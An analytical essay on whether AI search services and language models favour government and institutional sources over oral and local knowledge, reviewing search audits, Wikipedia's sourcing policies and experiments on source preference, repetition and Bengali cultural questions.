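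Pew Research Center found a larger difference in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. It collected the Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025 and reran them in April. Sites with .gov addresses made up 6% of the sources in AI summaries, three times their 2% share in standard results.

The mix of searches could explain that result. Only 18% of the searches produced a summary, and these tended to be longer searches and questions. Searches for a shop or a film rarely produce one, and they rarely lead to a ministry either. Suppose that government pages made up 6% of ordinary results for the searches with a summary and 1.1% for the rest. If Pew's 2% covers all searches, as seems likely, the overall figure would be:

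**0.18 × 6% + 0.82 × 1.1% ≈ 2%**

The summaries would then show three times the government share of ordinary results without any preference for government pages.

Grossman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the three Google systems on the same query. For the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources, they recorded which systems cited each source that appeared in any of the results. They then estimated how each trait of a site changed its chance of being cited, holding its popularity and other traits constant. AI Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions. In a separate set of questions about members of the US Congress and their election opponents, both also cited congress.gov less often than ordinary search did.

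This is the best evidence of the group. It suggests that Google's AI products in late 2025 relied on official sites slightly less than its ordinary search did, but it covers only one company. It also doesn't show whether ordinary search itself favours official sites. If Google's ranking system does favour them, the AI products could inherit part of that bias.

None of the audits included questions about customary land or the history of a village. On such questions, the government's page may be the only one online. If a service cites the land registry because it found nothing else, the citation is not evidence of a preference for registries. The user still sees only one side, and cannot tell from the link that the other side was missing from the index.

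### Small sites, forums and machine-written pages

AI search draws more on less popular websites than ordinary search does. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, 37.8% of the sources in ordinary Google results came from the 1,000 most popular domains, compared with about 28% of Gemini's. That could help a herders' association with a website. AI Overviews also cited YouTube more often than ordinary search did, and a video site is a likely place to find recordings of elders speaking.

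Obscure sites do not necessarily hold local knowledge, though. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 59.1% of the domains in their data were cited only once. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, and it flagged about 16%. Nearly all of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited domains. In their test, Pangram missed about a third of 105 articles from sites known for machine-written news, so the true share may be higher. An AI search service asked about an obscure custom could well cite a page that another model wrote.

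Some AI services hardly cite forums and social media, which are closer to the way people talk. These sites made up 13.4% of the ordinary Google results that Huang and colleagues collected and 8.5% of the AI Overview citations, but 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search and almost none of Perplexity's.

Even when an AI search system cites a forum post, its answer may use little of the post. Huang and colleagues split summaries into single factual statements and used a second model to judge which statements each cited page supported. They then compared the share of statements each page supported with the average for that answer. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages were 22.1 percentage points below average. Government pages were also below average in all three AI systems, by 3.5 to 4.6 points, while Wikipedia was 2.6 to 9.6 points above it.

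Part of the forum gap may come from the method. A long page has more passages, so one of them is more likely to match a statement. When the researchers averaged over a page's passages instead of taking the best match, the penalty for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Forum posts are often short, but the researchers did not report the forum figure using averages. The scores also don't show whether the unused text belonged in the answer.

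These results look more like a preference for edited reference works over informal writing than a preference for state sources. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini with search, which took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites, compared with 11.0% for ordinary Google. The two use different search systems, so the model may not be the cause of the difference.

### What Wikipedia counts as a source

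Wikipedia was the most cited single domain in both English-language audits, so its rules on evidence affect what many AI answers contain. Its core policy of "verifiability" requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. Another core policy, "no original research", bars editors from adding facts or conclusions that nobody has published elsewhere. Africa Is Country's *the sum* (2011) raises the question of what these policies mean for societies with rich oral cultures.

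An editor who has spent a year with the herders therefore cannot add their grazing rule to Wikipedia from personal knowledge. If an anthropologist publishes the rule in a book, the editor can cite the book, even though the anthropologist learned the rule by asking the same herders.

The rule requires that a source be published, though people often describe it as favouring print. A broadcast interview or a recording that a reputable archive has made public can count. The rule doesn't favour official records either. Under Wikipedia's guidance, editors should generally prefer secondary sources, such as histories and news reports, to raw documents, and should not use court records and similar public documents to support claims about living people. An editor who looked up the pasture in the land registry and concluded that the herders had no rights would be doing original research too. In an article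 on a land dispute, a good newspaper report of what the herders say could carry more weight than the registry entry.

So a model that relies on Wikipedia does not necessarily favour the state's account, but it misses whatever no scholar, journalist or broadcaster has covered. The two problems overlap where governments do most of the publishing.

### The oral citations project

Achal Prabhala, a writer in Bangalore, advised the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. In 2011 he set out to make up for the shortage of published sources in languages whose Wikipedias were still small. His team recorded interviews with people who knew a subject at first hand and tried using the recordings as citations. According to *People are Knowledge* (Krishna, 2011), the foundation funded the project as a short fellowship, with work in India and South Africa. A documentary film of the same name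 presented the idea.

In a description quoted in No Tech Magazine's *People Are Knowledge* (2012), the project acknowledges that printed works take time and care to produce, and that the existing rule's limit on sources "makes the enterprise workable". But it objects that print is concentrated in Europe, North America and a small part of Asia. Prabhala summarised the argument as "When books are scarce, people are knowledge" in Bubblegum Club's *Writer and activist Achal Prabhala on expanding the parameters*.

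On the Wikimedia Foundation's mailing list, a contributor who signed as Tom suggested extending the idea by recording interviews in richer countries too, including the UK, and perhaps starting a separate project to collect, host and translate oral evidence and make it easy to cite. One friendly reply is poor evidence of what editors in general thought. The proposal is also difficult under the existing policies, because an editor who records an interview and then cites it has created the source as well as used it, which is close to what the ban on original research is meant to prevent.

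The project did not settle the matter. Wikispore's *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, an undated planning page, says that oral and traditional knowledge still does not fit the "text-centric, academic-style citation practices" of the Wikimedia projects. It describes including such knowledge as part of the movement's 2030 goal of "knowledge equity". Verifiability and no original research remain core Wikipedia policies, with no general exception for oral testimony. In March 2026 volunteers published a framework for documenting oral histories. They considered the lack of a dependable system for citing such accounts a bigger obstacle than the accounts' reliability.

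### Should readers be able to check?

The case for Wikipedia's rule is strong. Anyone can edit the site, and most editors use pseudonyms, so a reader cannot know whether an editor really spoke to an elder. The reader can at least find a book that an editor cites. Without the rule, someone who wanted the pasture could invent a herder who said that anyone could take it.

A public recording lets readers confirm that the speaker exists and hear what she said, which is more than most people can check from a footnote to a rare book. But it doesn't show that her claim is true. Books have the same limitation, though an editor or reviewer has usually questioned the author before publication. Interviewers also choose whom to record. The next village may dispute one herder's account of a boundary, and a listener in another country would have no way to know.

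An archive independent of Wikipedia's editors would deal with the objection about original research, much as the mailing-list proposal envisaged. Checking what the speaker says would also require interviews with people on different sides and notes on how each of them came to know the boundary. A rule that accepts only published sources leaves publishers to provide the money and time for this work, and few will pay to document a pasture's boundary.

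AI search services do not have to follow Wikipedia's policy. A service could link directly to a recording and tell the user that it is one herder's account. But if it draws its answer from a Wikipedia article, it repeats the article's omissions. The user sees a link to a well-sourced page about the district, but no sign that the herders have their own rule.

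## An experiment that attributed the same fact to a government, a newspaper or a person

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, directly tested whether models themselves favour official sources, a question that the audits of AI search leave open. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind the best models of December 2026.

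### How the test worked

A model that learned the answer in training may ignore both sources, so the experiment needed facts that were new to the model. Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset and made 7,440 pairs of descriptions of them. The two descriptions in each pair were about equally plausible and differed in only one detail, such as a birth date or a budget.

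The researchers invented the sources too, because a model might react to a real newspaper's politics. The government sources had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". The others were newspapers, private people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Each prompt showed two tables with conflicting values and asked the model to pick one. For example, one table gave the birth date of Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner, as 15 October 1986, and the other gave it as 14 August 1987.

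The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to answer A, first with no sources on the tables and then with them:

**source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)**

The measurement without sources is needed because many models lean towards whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders. Suppose the registry gives the 1986 date and a social media user gives the 1987 date. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

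| Position of the registry's table | Probability of the 1986 date without sources | With sources | Source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Second | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Average | 50% | 61% | +11 points |

When the registry's table comes second, the registry's name raises the probability of the registry's date by 10 points, but only to 50%, so the model seems indifferent.

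### Governments first, then newspapers, then individuals

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, government agencies came first in the overall ranking, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. The models largely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same after several changes to the prompt, although after one rewording of the instructions only 9 models still ranked both kinds of institution highest.

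The margins could be small. In Gemma-3-4B, a government label raised a value's probability by 29.6 points against a table with no source, but by only 3.4 points against a social media user, so naming a source mattered much more for this model than whether the source was official. The words "No source available" may explain part of the larger figure, since they read like a warning. When the researchers left them out, the preference for institutions over unlabelled tables shrank, and naming an individual had mixed effects. Marking an elder's account "no source" in an archive might therefore harm it more than leaving the field blank.

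Most models only slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people, and newspapers from the same place as the person or event in question. Popularity had a more consistent effect, as every model tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. To check that the models weren't simply responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

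Asking a model whom it trusts doesn't reliably reveal these preferences. The researchers asked each of the 13 models about 15 contrasts. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it had shown with the tables.

Forcing a model to choose might also create a preference that it wouldn't otherwise show. The researchers repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible reply when two tables conflict and neither has a source. Most models gave this option little probability. When neither table had a source, its average probability ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. With sources added, 11 of the 13 models ranked the source types in the same order as in the forced choice.

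### When an official source deserves more weight

A preference for official sources is not in itself legibility bias, because the official source may be more reliable. Suppose a registry gets 5% of birth dates wrong and an anonymous social media user gets 30% wrong, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the registry is:

**(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 89%**

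A model that starts at 50% should then move 39 points towards the registry, so Gemma-3-4B's shift of 3.4 points would be far too small.

On other questions the registry may be the worse source. If it is wrong 40% of the time about who has actually grazed a pasture, and a neighbour is wrong 20% of the time, the same calculation gives the registry only a 27% chance of being right, so the model should move 23 points towards the neighbour. The published averages don't show whether any model would favour the neighbour in such a case, because they combine many kinds of question. A civil registry is a good authority on dates of birth but a doubtful one on hair colour or political affiliation, and the tables about fictional people contained all three.

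Schuster and colleagues say they are describing the models' preferences, not recommending them, and that no single ranking of sources suits every context. They hold that trust in institutions is "generally good", but warn that outside interests can lobby or capture an institution. They argue that institutions also tend to reproduce a society's inequalities of race and gender, and that on such matters a marginalised person may be more credible than the official account. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Their view is sound, but it gives developers no method for recognising when an institution is the less credible source.

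### Repeating a claim

The researchers then set one government table against a social media claim that was repeated or had more than one supporter. They measured how far each change moved the average model towards that claim, compared with a single table from one user.

| Social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
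| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |

The models responded mostly to the number of tables that contained a claim. They shifted about as far towards the claim when one user posted the same table twice as when a second user posted a matching table, and hardly at all when two users shared one table. Yet a duplicate table adds no evidence, and two users who agree are the same evidence whether their claim fills one table or two. Whenever the claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models stopped favouring the government's version.

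Repetition matters for land records because other sites copy them. A registry entry may reappear on a property portal, in a business directory and in a newspaper, and a search could place all four versions in the prompt beside a single page from a herders' association. The model might then answer with the registry's version even if it gives official labels little weight. In Gemma-3-4B, repetition moved the answer by 33.2 points, about ten times the 3.4-point advantage of a government label over a social media user. The same weakness could help the herders if many blogs repeated their account, and it could help a speculator who posted a false claim on a dozen sites.

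How software divides text can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting one source's text into four records increased its influence by 10 to 33 points, and merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32. Some of this came from the extra headings and labels. When both versions had identical formatting, the effect was 0.6 to 13 points.

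Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of them. They also asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of these claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, an open model from Microsoft, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

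When all three copies came from a single outlet, however, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. This fits poorly with the earlier experiment, in which the same small model followed a table that one user repeated. The results may conflict because choosing between two values is a different task from judging whether one claim is true. Either way, the size of the repetition effect in one test doesn't reliably predict its size in another.

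### Defending against copies and spam

A search service can remove duplicates before the model reads them. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, models that saw only one report from each detected group of copies accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims. The software detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded, so a spammer could evade it by using a chatbot to reword the copies.

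Removing duplicates can also do harm. Three elders from different families may describe a boundary in nearly the same words because they all know it well. Software that merges their accounts treats three witnesses as one, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that their accounts would then have less influence. The service needs to know how each speaker learned about the boundary to tell a copy from a second witness, and the wording alone may not reveal this.

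Instructions reduced the effect of repetition only a little. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned fully to its original ranking. Further training worked better for Gemma-3-4B and, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the repetition effect from 33.2 points to 7.2. It also raised the model's preference for governments over social media users from 3.4 points to 9.1, so making a model less susceptible to repetition can also strengthen its preference for official sources.

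Warning a model that reports are copies can also make it stop accepting true claims. Without a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most claims after a single report. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports came from one wire story, it stopped accepting false claims, but also true ones. A model that reacts like this might dismiss an oral account for having only one source, even if only one person still knows the story.

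### Real websites and newer models

Invented sources make an experiment easier to control, but models in use encounter names they know. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. The researchers attached different names to news stories and papers with the same meaning. Several models consistently favoured some names over others, and larger models generally had stronger preferences.

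The researchers also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with three articles per event: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

The models' preferences varied with the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. To treat registries and herders fairly, a model would also need to vary its source preferences by subject. Khan and colleagues did not test this, and they take no position on whether source preferences are desirable.

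In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, working as agents, which carry out a task by searching and choosing for themselves. The agents searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, all 12 favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target.

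These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. The agents typically picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Favoured sites might have had better items in ways the listed requirements missed, so the researchers also swapped only the site names on pairs that met the same requirements. Every model still selected an item more often under a favoured name, by 2.5 to 65 points depending on the model and the type of search.

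Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise in post-training. They trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products, rewarding them for picking the better one. The name of an invented shop accompanied the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases. When the name accompanied the better product only half the time in training, the models chose the shop about half the time. A preference for ministries could develop in the same way if their documents usually contain the right answer in training. Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same Llama base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences, which also suggests that post-training matters.

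The agents relied on a shop's reputation partly to guess missing information. If a product page omitted the price, an agent might assume that a favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. A model might also assume less about an oral account that includes dates, places and how the speaker knows, although nobody has tested this.

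Other work suggests that sources have too little influence on models. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on numerical claims attributed to 132 real news sites. Reliable sites changed the models' answers barely more than unreliable ones did. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were weak, and newer and larger models were no better at weighing reliability. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight agents on 450 tasks. Changing only the authority behind a statement changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence.

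These results are compatible with a preference for official sources, because a model can respond to obvious signs of authority even if it is poor at identifying accurate sources. For instance, *AuthorityBench* (2026) reports that models associate web addresses ending in .gov with higher authority. Such an address is much weaker evidence of a source's accuracy than its track record on the question at hand.

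*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these experiments, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang presented the same everyday sentence either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that", and measured how far it moved the model's probability for a related claim. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved that probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less. It is reasonable to give an anonymous report somewhat less weight. The test had no official source, so it can't show whether these models would give less weight to a named villager than to a ministry.

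### Elders and spiritual explanations

None of the sources that Schuster and colleagues used was an elder, a community or an oral tradition. The private individuals were mostly identified only by name, with nothing to show how they knew the fact. An elder who has lived beside a pasture for sixty years is a better witness to its use than a stranger, but the prompts included no such details. All the text was in English, and the newspaper and personal names followed American patterns. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Many current models reason before they answer, which might make them more likely to take into account the limits of a registry's records, or to produce a justification for trusting them.

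Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested something closer to traditional testimony on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of them found obscure New Age statements more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, whereas people in an earlier study had trusted the scientist more. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most models found the scientist more credible. This is some evidence that models don't have a fixed ranking of sources with institutional experts always on top. A model might well trust an elder most about ritual but a surveyor most about acreage.

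Guan also invented a river village where one man had forecast the water level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in only 10. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit when he proposed natural causes for local events, but almost no extra credit when he proposed spiritual ones. They also gave his natural explanations less credit if he said a river spirit had told him the water levels. Many oral traditions combine natural and spiritual claims. An elder may correctly remember which fields a flood covered and also say that an angry spirit sent it. A model that discounts the whole account because of the spirit would lose the evidence about the fields.

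## Tests on Bengali local knowledge, with and without the evidence supplied

If a model overlooks local knowledge only because its training text lacked it, supplying that knowledge should fix the answer. Hasan, Naswan and colleagues tested this in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (May 2026) with 717 questions about Bengali culture. They asked each question in Bangla and in English, once on its own and once with a passage that contained the answer.

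The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. All were recent in May, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

### Where the questions came from

The researchers collected the questions by hand into a dataset called CulturalNB, which covers history and politics, art and literature, religion and folklore, geography, and traditional medicine. About a third of the items came from books and a quarter from Wikipedia. Another 12.4% (about 89 items) came from oral traditions, and only 1% (about seven) came from government documents.

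Bilingual annotators translated everything into English without AI tools and gave each fact one label for the main basis of its standing. They chose formal institutions for 374 items, local consensus for 191, specialist groups for 106 and oral tradition for 46. About twice as many items came from oral sources as were labelled oral tradition, so the annotators often thought that an account collected by word of mouth rested mainly on something else.

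Most of the dataset is therefore local knowledge that someone has already written down, usually in Bangla. No question sets a government record against an oral account. The test is closely related to the question of records, but it measures whether models replace local answers with more widely known ones, and what kind of authority they appeal to.

### How the two main rates work

One question is about the name of the special handmade towel, or gamcha, that weavers make in Jugihati, in the Gopalganj district of Bangladesh. The answer is "Buti gamcha". Without the passage, GPT-5.4 called it the Jugihati gamcha in both languages, which is just the place name followed by the word for the towel. The human judge classed this as global dominance, "overwriting local knowledge with a globally legible pattern".

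The model apparently didn't know the towel's name and made up "Jugihati gamcha" from the words of the question. That isn't the name of a famous towel, so the answer, though bad, looks more like a guess than a preference for global over local knowledge.

The towel counts towards the first of the paper's two main measures:

**global substitution rate = knowledge gaps filled with a globally dominant answer ÷ all knowledge gaps**

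A knowledge gap is a question for which the judge decides that the model lacked the local knowledge. The rate is the share of these gaps that the model fills with globally dominant answers, counting only items that the annotators had marked as local or contested. For example, a model that does this for 120 of 200 gaps has a rate of 60%.

The other measure concerns the explanation that each model had to give with its answer:

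**institutional bias rate = answers justified mainly by institutional authority ÷ all answers**

"Institutional" is much broader here than "official". The judges' instructions give Wikipedia, research papers and formal history as examples, so an answer that relied on a folklorist's book would count as institutional, even if the folklorist had learned everything in it from villagers.

Hasan and colleagues describe the bias as an appeal to institutions when the fact rests on local or oral knowledge, but the formula also counts answers about every other fact. Institutions are the main support for 52% of the items, so a model that cites a formal history for one of those facts adds to its bias rate even though the citation is appropriate.

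### How often models appealed to institutions

Two AI models, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral 4 Small, judged all the answers, and their ratings differed widely. Without the passage, the institutional bias rate ranged from 9% to 24% in GPT-5.4-mini's ratings and from 22% to 64% in Mistral's.

A native Bengali speaker also rated the answers two models gave to the Bangla questions without the passage. The speaker's ratings gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an institutional bias rate of 56%, compared with 53% from Mistral's ratings and 17% from GPT-5.4-mini's. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 31% from the speaker, 22% from Mistral and 13% from GPT-5.4-mini. The speaker's rates were closer to Mistral's for both models, but one person's ratings of two models can't establish which judge is more accurate for the other seven.

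The appendix has separate figures for each kind of support, which are more useful than the overall rate. Averaged over the nine models, the rates for questions in English were:

| Main support for the fact | Judge | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions (374 items) | GPT-5.4-mini | 27% | 21% |
| | Mistral 4 Small | 66% | 56% |
| Oral tradition (46 items) | GPT-5.4-mini | 3% | Under 1% |
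| | Mistral 4 Small | 33% | 9% |

Both judges found that models appealed to institutions far more often when institutions were the main support for an item. For oral items in Bangla, even Mistral found such appeals in an average of only 8% of answers without the passage and 5% with it. The subject made a similar difference. Among Bangla answers given without the passage, Mistral found appeals to institutions in 42% to 82% of those about history and politics, but in only 2% to 18% of those about traditional medicine and ecology.

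This is roughly what a sensible person would do. The worrying result is for oral items in English, where Mistral rated 33% of answers as leaning on formal authority when a model had only its training to rely on. With the passage in the prompt, that fell to 9%. So for oral knowledge, most of the apparent institutional bias disappeared once the model had the local account. Hasan and colleagues stress that evidence doesn't eliminate the bias. That is true of the overall rate, but much of the remaining bias comes from items that institutions support.

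There are only 46 oral items, so one answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points. The prompts also included an instruction to answer "only from the cultural context of a Bengali community". A user who asks a question without that instruction might get more appeals to institutions.

### Why the answers seemed to get worse with the evidence

The substitution rate behaved very differently. These are again averages over the nine models:

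| Language of the question | Judge | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla | GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 32% |
| | Mistral 4 Small | 64% | 65% |
| English | GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 75% |
| | Mistral 4 Small | 78% | 84% |

In English, the substitution rate was higher with the passage for all nine models when GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and for seven when Mistral did. Taken at face value, these results mean that models given the local answer were more likely to replace it with a global one. Hasan and colleagues conclude that substitution is not simply a result of missing knowledge, and that English draws models towards globally dominant interpretations even when the evidence is supplied.

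The rate could rise even if the passages help the model. The model with 200 gaps and 120 substitutions has a rate of 60%. If the passages let it answer 120 of the 200 questions properly, 80 gaps remain. If 64 of those are substitutions, the rate rises to 80%, although the number of substitutions has almost halved.

The appendix rules this out, because the gaps did not shrink. For English questions, both judges found more knowledge gaps with the passage than without it for all nine models. GPT-5.4's gaps rose from 44% of questions to 52% according to GPT-5.4-mini, and from 31% to 39% according to Mistral. It is hard to believe that supplying the answer increased the models' knowledge gaps. Models also expressed uncertainty less often with the passage, but the drop was never more than seven points, even though the passage supplied the answer.

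A more likely explanation is that the judges lacked the correct answers. According to the paper, judges received the local evidence where applicable, but the published instructions for identifying knowledge gaps and global dominance have fields only for the question and the model's response. If GPT-5.4-mini has no information about the Buti gamcha, it can't distinguish the right name from an invented one, and its instructions list invention as a sign of a knowledge gap. They also list global substitution as a sign of a gap, so the two parts of the rate aren't independent.

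A third measure, "epistemic perspective coverage", supports this reading. Here a judge does compare the viewpoints in the response with those in the reference answer. The score also reflects whether the response gives the global view about as much space as the reference does. Every model's score improved when the passage was present, in both languages. Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Folklore*, likewise found that context substantially improved every model's performance on another set of Bengali questions, about folk traditions, cooking and dialects.

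The models probably did use the passages, then, and the rise in substitution reflects the metric more than the models' behaviour. That doesn't explain why the rate rose in English and hardly moved in Bangla. The models may have written more generic answers in English, or the judges may have been more likely to see a global narrative in fluent English prose. The human rater saw no English answers and none written with a passage, so neither possibility can be checked against human judgement.

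The rater's figures also reveal a difference in how the judges used the label. Among knowledge gaps, the human found more substitution than either AI judge: 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. But across all the answers, the human found global dominance *less* often than they did, in 21% of Claude's answers and 28% of GPT-5.4's, while the AI judges' figures ranged from 31% to 49%. The human found gaps in 33.8% of Claude's answers and 37.1% of GPT-5.4's, and the numbers fit together exactly:

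**0.338 × 0.632 = 0.214 and 0.371 × 0.745 = 0.276**

The rater seems to have applied the label "global dominance" only to answers that were also wrong or evasive, whereas the AI judges applied it to many answers they considered correct. A correct answer can still leave out the local view, but a reader who takes "global dominance" to mean that the local answer is missing will get an exaggerated picture from the AI judges' labels.

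A simpler experiment would avoid most of this. Models could answer in both languages, with and without the passage, and Bengali speakers could mark each answer right or wrong against the reference.

The judges found less substitution on average for oral items than for institutional ones, in both languages and with or without the passage. In English without the passage, GPT-5.4-mini's averages were 54% for oral items and 70% for institutional ones. Some of the oral figures rest on very few answers (GPT-5.4's rate of 85.7% in one condition is what six answers out of seven would give), so this is weak evidence that oral knowledge is less likely to be replaced. The results do count against the idea that models are especially prone to overwrite oral knowledge.

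### Whether asking in the local language helps

An August 2026 test on three Indian traditions contradicted the advice to ask in Bangla if English pulls answers away from local knowledge. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for short stories or poems in the style of Bengali folk tales, classical Tamil Sangam poetry, and the Pabuji epic, which priests in Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll. A program scored how similar each of the 54 outputs was to genuine passages, with 1 as a perfect match.

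| Tradition | English prompt | Regional-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic (Hindi prompt) | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Sangam poetry (Tamil prompt) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Bengali folk tales (Bengali prompt) | 0.67 | 0.39 |

However, the genuine passages were all English translations, and the program had learned mainly from English and other well-resourced languages. A faithful story in Bengali could score badly because of its language. Rathore acknowledges this problem, and also did not test the differences for statistical significance. The scores therefore can't show that regional-language prompts produce worse stories.

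The Bengali tales come from a collection that Lal Behari Day published in English in 1883, so the scores measure closeness to one written record of an oral tradition. A village storyteller who faithfully told her own tradition's version would lose points where it differed from Day's. This is a small example of the problem that legibility describes.

In *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments*, González Cantera and Bonacchi (2025) found a different pattern when they asked ChatGPT-4o in Spanish and English about three memorial sites: the Valley of the Fallen, built under Franco in Spain; the ESMA museum in Buenos Aires, a former navy school where Argentina's dictatorship tortured prisoners; and the monument to Salvador Allende, the Chilean president whom the army overthrew in 1973. The answers favoured dominant, capitalist and government-aligned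 perspectives, often with far-right rhetoric, and particularly in Spanish.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether models favour the state, and the results were worse in the local language. That fits the earlier finding by Waight and colleagues that models describe a government more favourably in its own country's language. But the study covers one model and three sites, and the result depends on how two researchers read the answers. "Government-aligned" and "far-right" can also describe opposing positions. When the study came out, Socialists led Spain's government, the left governed Chile, and Javier Milei, on the right, was president of Argentina. A model that sided with all three governments would have favoured the left in Spain and Chile and the right in Argentina.

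### Recognising a name and producing it

A model could also learn a local account and still leave it out of an answer, so the omission would not show that the account was missing from training. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked for such unexpressed knowledge inside 18 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They chose 27 roles that recur in mythology, such as the supreme sky god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions.

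They tested the models in three ways:

| Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity as it processes a name and a role, and guesses which of the ten cultures the name belongs to | 79% |
| The model picks the right name for a culture from ten options, one from each culture | 67% |
| The model produces the name without options | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but suppress it when they generate an answer. In every model, the most common outcome was that the classifier identified the culture but the model failed to give the right name. The researchers also copied internal states from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another. This changed the preferred name most often in the last quarter or so of the model's layers, which suggests that the model selects the name late.

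"Suppress" may be too strong, because the classifier and the multiple-choice question both supply the name, whereas the open question requires the model to recall it. Many people could recognise Väinämöinen as a Finnish name but not name a hero of Finnish epic, and we wouldn't say they were suppressing the answer. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60%, so the models' internal activity added about 19 points.

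The wrong answers don't look much like suppression either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If Zeus were displacing less famous sky gods, models should repeatedly answer "Zeus". The one clear case of a dominant tradition displacing another was in the multiple-choice test, where 49% of the wrong answers about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

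Rathore describes an earlier study with a similar claim. In *TALES* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of stories that models wrote about Indian identities, although models answered about 77% of direct questions on the same material correctly in English. They took this as evidence that models have the facts and fail to apply them. But a story has many chances to go wrong. If each story contained eight cultural details (an invented number) and the model got each one right 77% of the time, independently of the others, the share of stories with an error would be:

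**1 − 0.77⁸ ≈ 88%**

The two figures are therefore compatible with a model that applies its knowledge as well in stories as in direct answers.

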